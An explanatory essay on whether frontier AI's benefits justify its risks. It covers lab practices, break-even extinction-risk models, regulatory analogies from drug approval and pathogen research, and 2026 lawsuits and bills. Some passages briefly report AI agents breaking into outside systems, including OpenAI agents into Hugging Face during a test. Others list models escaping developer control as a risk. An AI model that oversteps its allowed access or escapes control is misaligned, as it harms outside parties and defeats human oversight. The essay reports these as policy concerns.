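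This objection is also weaker for a frontier lab than for a charity, because frontier labs make up a large part of the market that would outweigh everyone else's efforts. They decide how to use large amounts of computing power and what some of the best researchers in the field work on.

#### Useful tools may speed up everything

A protective tool might attract investment to AI or make AI research itself faster. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive sooner too, and the gap between the two might not shrink. Forethought replies that this depends on the tool. Negotiation software is peripheral to AI research, so its effect on the general pace of AI progress is probably tiny. Automating research in one field could speed up others, which should count against it.

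Automated safety research is the hardest case, because an agent that can run safety experiments can also run experiments to make models more capable. Nielsen and others think some safety work has already sped up progress toward superintelligence. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

### Do the labs follow the idea?

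Anthropic says it hopes to "differentially accelerate benefits". It could do that by promoting good uses of a model it would have built anyway, but differential technology development would require a lab to change which capabilities it builds or the order in which it builds them.

There is plenty of evidence that labs favour some applications. Examples include Anthropic's discounts for nonprofits and OpenAI's plans for vetted biologists. In 2023 OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for safety research. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs software flaws, and reported that the agent had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months.

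The sums are small compared with the labs' revenue. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in as much in about 14 hours as it committed to Project Glasswing in donations and free use of its model. This comparison leaves out staff time, but it also counts the free use at full value, which is probably more than it cost Anthropic to provide.

Labs could also choose their protective applications better. In Project Glasswing, the bottleneck was repairs, so improving the tools that write and test patches would probably have reduced risk more than finding flaws faster. CodeMender targets the right problem, though volunteers still have to review its patches.

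There is much less evidence that labs choose capabilities in this way. Two examples are Anthropic's training of Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's removal of hacking material. Google DeepMind has built specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, and Nielsen sees the lab and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, as leaning towards using AI for science. But Google builds these systems alongside its general-purpose Gemini models, so it is speeding up a possible substitute without holding back the riskier technology.

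The largest conflict is over automated AI research. MacAskill would restrict this capability before almost any other, while OpenAI lists an automated researcher first among its goals. The labs can reply that the same systems will automate safety work, which Forethought also wants to speed up. But this helps only if safety work gets a large enough share of the computing power, and OpenAI's record gives some reason to doubt that it will. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it.

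OpenAI came closer to the idea when it paused training in August 2026, holding back a dangerous capability while it improved its monitoring. But in the safest version of the worked example, developers hold back the dangerous capability until the defence is ready. OpenAI resumed most of its training after two weeks, and Pachocki acknowledged the next month that monitoring was still an unsolved problem.

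## How large would the benefits have to be?

When a lab can't build the safer capability first, someone has to judge how much risk the benefits would justify. Economists and philosophers have estimated this for an extreme case, in which advanced AI either makes life much better or kills everyone. The highest risk they find acceptable ranges from under 1% to almost 100%, depending on their assumptions.

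### The break-even risk

Let V₀ be the value of life without the technology, and Vₐ its value with the technology if all goes well. Suppose the technology has a probability p of killing everyone, and count that outcome as zero. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)Vₐ on average, while holding back is worth V₀. The gamble is worth taking when (1 − p)Vₐ is greater than V₀, so the break-even risk is

p∗ = 1 − V₀/Vₐ

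If the technology would make life 25% better, for example, the break-even risk is 20%.

Economists value wealth using a utility function, which converts consumption (what people spend on goods and services) into well-being. Extra money adds less well-being as people get richer, and a number called risk aversion sets how quickly the gains shrink. When risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, utility approaches a ceiling, however much people consume.

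This simplified, single-period illustration sets today's consumption at 1 and today's utility at 6. The 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), in which Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If consumption is c, utility is 6 + ln c in the logarithmic case and 7 − 1/c with a risk aversion of 2.

| What the technology brings | Value without it | Value with it | Break-even risk |
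|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the consumption, logarithmic utility | 6 | 8.3 | 28% |
| Ten times the consumption, risk aversion of 2 | 6 | 6.9 | 13% |
| Unlimited consumption, risk aversion of 2 | 6 | 7 | 14% |
| Twice as many healthy years, same consumption | 6 | 12 | 50% |

Longer life counts for much more than wealth because it adds whole years, while wealth only improves years that people would have had anyway. Doubling lifespan adds as many years as extinction would take away, each worth the full 6. With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth adds only 1 to the value of a year already worth 6.

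The 50% figure assumes that people value a distant year of life as much as the next one. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this amounts to a coin flip between living twice as long and dying immediately, which few people would accept. When he instead uses a value from health economics that makes each extra year count for a little less than the one before, the break-even risk falls from 50% to 40%.

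### How much risk Jones's models accept

In his first model, Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a risk of 1% a year, that threshold is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, and its value rises as people get richer, so society should use the AI for a while and then stop.

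In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and utility is logarithmic, society should use it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of economic growth to risk is only 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risks to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

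His second model has a single risk at the start, so it gives a break-even figure directly. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

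With a risk aversion of 2, unlimited consumption justifies a 7.1% risk of extinction. This is half the figure in the one-period example because ordinary growth would eventually make people much richer even without AI. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that unlimited consumption would justify almost any risk short of certain extinction.

If he is right about that, wealth alone can justify only a few percent chance that AI kills everyone. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and a risk aversion of 2 or 3, would need AI to extend lives as well to justify building it. So far, the evidence that AI will extend lives is limited to a handful of promising drugs.

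Jones's figures for longer life also generously assume that the death rate would never fall without AI. At his discount rate, AI halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk before counting any extra wealth. If doctors would have halved it without AI after 50 years, the figure drops to 16%, because AI would only bring the gain sooner.

A risk below the break-even level can still be too high if someone could reduce it cheaply. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to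 address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even if one gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

### What if society can wait?

The break-even formula compares only two options, proceeding now and never proceeding. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until safety research has lowered the risk.

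Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. They assume that there is a 20% chance a disaster is coming, that it would take 20 years to arrive on average, and that half of the sectors using the technology by then couldn't switch back. Under these assumptions, if no disaster has happened, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to start in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and expand as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

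If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. In the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay is a small loss compared with an enormous long-run gain. The result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

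Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Governments could correct this with taxes, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits some AI risks better than others. It assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how much they use the technology. The labs argue that researchers have to build powerful models to find out what is wrong with them, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might speed up learning. Slow adoption would also do little to prevent harm that a model causes inside the lab before any customer has it.

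Bostrom is much less patient. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

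Bostrom then lets society wait while researchers make the technology safer. If they cut the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best choice in his model is to launch immediately when the risk starts at 5%, wait about eight months when it starts at 20%, and wait about nine years when it starts at 50%. Valuing future years less, at a discount rate of 3%, lengthens the last two delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

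Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. The best pause would then come after building the system and before deploying it widely, and would usually last between a few months and a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, speeding up the earlier stages would also be beneficial. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

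The short delays depend partly on how Bostrom models death. He gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, about 2.5%, which produces the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the near future. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Using the actual death rate lowers that threshold to about 6%. It would rise again as people now alive grew older, but the best delay for a 20% risk would probably be years instead of months.

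The deaths that delay would cause are still the strongest argument against waiting for near-certainty. If superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, each year of delay would lead to 62 million preventable deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives on average. On a simple count of lives, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. The actual threshold is lower, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most patients.

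Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Who is missing from the calculation?

#### Future generations

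Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and including them can completely change the answer, depending on what would happen to them without the technology.

Suppose that future generations together count ten times as much as everyone alive today, and that AI would raise consumption tenfold. With a risk aversion of 2, the break-even risk is 13% if every generation gains equally, because counting future generations increases the losses and the gains in the same proportion. If later generations would have become just as rich without AI, they bear the risk but gain nothing, and the break-even risk falls to about 1.2%.

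When Jones gives the future more weight in his model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 3, it falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. The results differ because people in the model eventually get rich without AI but never live longer without it. The 90% figure is therefore unreliable if medicine would keep improving without AI.

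A common reply is that governments answer to living voters and can't impose huge costs on them for the sake of people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley accept much of this in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, but argue that governments should still spend far more on preventing catastrophes because standard cost-benefit analysis supports it without giving special weight to the distant future.

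#### People who never agreed

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but a lab that builds superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, most of whom nobody has asked. Some of them would refuse whatever the odds. An average can also obscure how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected share of people who die. Few people who might accept a 97% chance that everyone dies would accept the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years, but his simplest model would treat the two as equal.

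Jones makes a similar simplification in the other direction. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse and want a stricter limit.

Defenders can reply that delay is also imposed without consent, on patients who would have chosen the gamble. This is a fair objection to treating inaction as neutral, but it doesn't give a lab the authority to choose for everyone. The lab's people may also be unusually willing to take the risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

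#### Unequal gains

People would also gain different amounts. In the one-period example with a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 26% risk for a tenfold increase, while someone who consumes five times the average would accept only 2.6%. For similar reasons, Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. He adds that society should accept shorter delays if it gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

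The argument for hurrying to help the world's poor works only if the benefits reach them. If the tenfold increase went to a random tenth of the population and everyone else stayed the same, the break-even risk would fall from 13% to 1.5%. If the increase went to the richest tenth, the break-even risk would be lower still. A lab that makes this argument should therefore explain how poor people would get the new medicines and the extra income.

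### How wide should the margin be?

When the expected benefits barely exceed the expected costs, a small mistake in either estimate can turn a good gamble into a bad one. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He says benefits of 1.1 times the costs wouldn't be enough, but ten times might be if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten. He also wants developers to examine benefits and costs with equal rigour and have independent people review the case.

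In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code, and correcting it revealed cases in which pausing was the best choice.

Saunders doesn't give a formula, but one way to apply his margin is to require the expected gain, (1 − p)(Vₐ − V₀), to be at least ten times the expected loss, pV₀.

| Benefit | Break-even risk | Highest risk with a tenfold margin |
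|---|---|---|
| Ten times the consumption, risk aversion of 2 | 13% | 1.5% |
| Ten times the consumption, logarithmic utility | 28% | 3.7% |
| Twice as many healthy years | 50% | 9% |
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 77% |

The margin matters far less when the promised benefits are extravagant than when they are modest. A developer that predicts 1,400-year lifespans can pass the test while taking a 77% risk of killing everyone. Saunders's demand for equal rigour is therefore at least as important as the size of the margin, because it would stop a developer from weighing a speculative benefit against a carefully measured risk.

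A tenfold margin could also block a careful developer whose main benefit is displacing a reckless one. Suppose the careful project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and would replace a project with a 40% chance. The risk it prevents is only eight times the risk it creates, so it fails the test, even though the world would be much safer if it went ahead. But the strength of this objection depends on the evidence that the other project is real, that it is that dangerous, and that the careful one would stop it.

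### Have the labs done this calculation?

No frontier lab appears to have published a calculation of how large the benefits would have to be to justify the risks. Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations come closest in form, but they don't include a numerical value for the benefits or an overall probability for the catastrophes.

The models above also can't be applied directly to a lab's decision, because they are about whether humanity should have advanced AI at all. A lab decides about one model at a time, and usually only about having it somewhat sooner. Suppose a new model would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 40.1, or about five weeks each, which would be a remarkable achievement for a single product. By the same formula, that would justify adding at most a 0.25% chance of killing everyone, or about 0.025% with Saunders's margin. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic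 harm from misalignment as "low", but without a number nobody can tell whether the risk is within those limits.

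## Who should decide whether the benefits are large enough?

At present, the developer usually decides whether the benefits are large enough, and it makes more money if it decides they are. Anthropic's executives approve its risk-benefit determinations, and METR has reviewed only parts of the company's risk assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developer or by assessors it has chosen.

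A developer knows its model best, so it will have to supply much of the evidence no matter who decides whether the benefits are large enough. But it doesn't also have to make that decision. In drug approval, radiation protection and some research on dangerous pathogens, the people who want to go ahead have to convince someone else.

### Drug approval

FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how officials decide whether a company can sell a new drug in the United States. The company has to provide substantial evidence that the drug has the effect it claims. Since every drug can do harm, the company also has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. If it can't, the drug stays off the market, even if nobody has proved it dangerous.

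Drug companies normally name a clinical trial's main outcome and method of analysis before they see the results. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report whichever looked best. If a company tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect. Anthropic, by contrast, chose which benefits to list in its Risk Reports when its models were already in use.

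FDA reviewers fill in a table rather than reduce the decision to a number. Under each of four headings, they record the evidence and uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. A lab could use the same headings for a model that finds software flaws.

| FDA heading | For a drug | For a flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How serious the disease is, and for whom | How much damage unrepaired flaws do, and to whom |
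| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work | What older models or more money for maintainers would achieve |
| Benefit | Effects that matter to patients, their size and how long they last | Attacks prevented, or at least patches installed |
| Risk and risk management | Side effects, misuse and ways to limit them | Attacks enabled, and how well filters and vetting work |

Under the second heading, the FDA considers something close to counterfactual benefit. It tolerates less risk when safer treatments exist or when the people taking the drug are healthy, and it accepts more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment.

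The FDA can also approve a drug only for patients whose benefits outweigh their risks, which resembles a restricted release. For controlled substances such as opioids, it counts the harm to people who misuse the drug or take it by accident, whether or not they are the intended patients. If it expects a drug to do more harm than good across the whole group of patients, it will refuse approval even if some of them would gladly take the drug.

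### Radiation protection

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose recommendations shape most countries' radiation safety laws, has a rule called justification, under which any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Those who propose a new use of radiation have to make the case for it, and a government or national regulator usually judges whether it would benefit society as a whole.

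Besides passing this test, operators have to keep doses as low as they reasonably can and stay below fixed limits. For a member of the public, the recommended limit from planned activities is 1 millisievert a year, less than half of what people receive on average from natural sources. The limits don't apply to patients having scans or radiotherapy, because the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. Most people a dangerous AI model could harm are more like the neighbours of a nuclear plant than like its customers or a hospital's patients.

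In 2010, after an application from the Nuclear Industry Association, British ministers decided that two new reactor designs were justified. They weighed the expected benefits, greater energy security and lower carbon emissions, against the harm to health from radiation. The evidence for such a decision is broader and looser than in a drug trial. Each decision covered a design, so ministers didn't have to make a new one for every power station. An AI regulator could similarly decide once whether a kind of capability, such as writing exploits without human help, is worth having and under what conditions.

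### Pathogen research

Some virologists alter pathogens to learn what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. They argue that this helps the world recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. This research is the closest of the three parallels to frontier AI, because the researchers create the danger to defend against it.

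In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's 2016 report, more than 1,000 pages long, quantified the risk of laboratory accidents but described the benefits only in words. Anthropic's August Risk Report has the same imbalance. An independent judge won't necessarily produce the missing figures, because the benefits of research are hard to estimate even for people who have no stake in the answer.

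The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review for proposals likely to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers from across the health department asked whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and whether the same question could be answered more safely. Scientists had to satisfy the reviewers before getting the money. But the agency that wanted to fund the work chose which proposals to refer, and it referred only a handful.

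A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and told officials to replace the policy. The government has gone from pausing this research to reviewing it and back to pausing it, partly because each administration can rewrite the rules. The rules also work mainly through federal grants, whereas frontier labs raise their money privately, so conditions on research funding would give a government little control over them.

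The question about safer methods would still be useful for AI. A lab that wants to train a model with strong biological skills could be required to explain why a specialised system, or a model trained on filtered data, wouldn't deliver most of the benefit.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI?

A drug has one stated use, or a few, while a model has thousands, too many to run a trial for each. A regulator could instead concentrate on the dangerous capabilities and ask what benefits depend on each one. The FDA doesn't examine every use of a drug either, since doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. Concentrating on dangerous capabilities works best when a lab can separate or restrict them, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. When it can't, the regulator has to judge the model as a whole, and the evidence of benefit will be much less precise.

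Delay also leads to deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would save 1,000 more lives a year than existing models do, and that a review takes three months. The delay would lead to 250 deaths. If the review has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 50,000 people, it saves 500 lives on average and is worth the wait. If the model would save 10,000 more lives a year, the same delay would lead to 2,500 deaths, and the review would not be worth it. So the time allowed for a review should depend on the size of the benefit, and a lab that wants a quick answer would have a reason to measure that benefit. The FDA already makes a similar trade-off through accelerated approval, which lets some drugs for serious diseases reach patients while important uncertainties remain.

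Regulators' incentives can make them too cautious, just as profit can make developers take too much risk. Officials are likely to get more blame for approving a drug that kills people than for delaying one that would have saved lives. Publishing an estimate of the harm caused by each delay would help outsiders notice when regulators are being too cautious.

The comparison with drugs is weakest for catastrophes. After approving a drug, the FDA can watch for rare side effects, add warnings or require further studies. Nobody could learn from a disaster that kills everyone, and a regulator can't recall a model's weights once they are published. AI systems can also do harm before release, unlike a drug in a warehouse. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Some reviews would therefore have to take place before training or internal use, just as risky pathogen experiments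 are reviewed before they begin.

### What courts already weigh

American courts weigh a product's usefulness against its harm when someone claims that its design is defective. In many states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. But in California, under the state supreme court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Juries can consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been.

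For an AI model, the alternative design might be the same model with less dangerous training data. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without hacking material could be evidence that such a design was feasible. But courts haven't settled when software counts as a product, and they usually apply this test after someone has been hurt, which makes it a poor way to handle a disaster that could bankrupt the company responsible.

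California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows courts to stop them. In one test for unfairness, courts weigh the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. California courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether an activity is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a community's health, comfort or property.

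#### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its case from the AI companies' own statements. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The plaintiffs also say that AI agents have already broken into outside systems, and that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm.

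Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

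The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, the claim to which the usefulness of AI would most obviously be relevant. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, which matters because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property.

Meta declined to comment and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

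The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but they don't show how large it is or what would be lost in a freeze. A judge may also be reluctant to halt a whole industry while Congress is considering how to regulate it. Even so, if the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might reveal whether any company has privately estimated the benefits and risks of its models.

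Other cases would put the burden of proof more directly on OpenAI. Claims Journal reports that eight states want courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Its objection is reasonable, because a court order against one lab could let another take the lead.

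An antitrust suit filed in September makes the opposite accusation, that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow down, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A law that set the pace for everyone would address both complaints better than separate court orders.

### The EU's Code of Practice

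The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are severe harms that could spread widely. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with those duties.

A developer that follows the code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It normally defines measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then judges whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it has to reduce that risk before going further with development, release or use. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it.

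The developer therefore decides first, but has to defend the decision to a regulator with legal powers. This is a stronger check than a voluntary framework but a weaker one than drug approval, where the company must wait for permission.

The code's test for accepting a risk neither requires an estimate of the benefits nor specifies how much benefit would make a higher risk acceptable. As with OpenAI's framework, a developer that expects large benefits could still accept more risk without citing them as the reason.

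One defence of leaving benefits out is that customers can judge a product's usefulness better than officials can. That argument works well for a spreadsheet but badly when the product harms people who never bought it, because customers have little reason to consider that harm.

### The US bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

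| Bill | Main requirement | Who evaluates the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

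Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a model would stay off the market until the government approved it. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. It would cover models that a lab keeps for itself, let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, arguing that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their models are widely used.

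The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Mythos Preview went from a restricted release to a filtered public version in a few months.

As Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, regulators would judge whether a model is too dangerous, but the developer wouldn't have to show that it is worth having. That may be enough if the safety standards are very strict. If the standards allow some risk of catastrophe, officials will have to decide how much, and it would be strange to do so without considering what the public gets in return.

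Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

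Under this draft, uncertainty would favour release, which is the reverse of the rule for drugs. The damage threshold is fairly low, but it would be hard to show that a danger is "imminent" when it may take years to appear. Such a requirement makes sense for restraining a government that might otherwise block models for political reasons, but it serves the public less well if the main problem is that nobody can measure the risk.

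Senators had considered other approaches earlier in the autumn. Negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). By passing a ban, Congress would decide in advance that no benefit could justify the risk.

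### What the public thinks

Estimating how likely a model is to cause a disaster takes expertise, but deciding how much risk people should have to bear also depends on values, and experts have no special authority over those.

Americans tend to rate AI's risks higher than its benefits. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults in June 2025, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high, while 25% said the same of the benefits. An earlier Pew survey found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts know more about the technology, but many of them also earn their living from it.

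People also seem willing to accept slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. These surveys came before the break-ins of 2026 and AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hashim and colleagues report a more recent poll, for the newsletter Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

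None of these questions directly measures whether people think the benefits justify the risks. Someone can rate both as high and still want to go ahead, and people can easily support a slowdown when the question doesn't mention its downsides. A better survey would offer specific trades, such as waiting two more years for a cancer drug in return for a smaller chance of a catastrophe, and vary the numbers to find where people's answers change.
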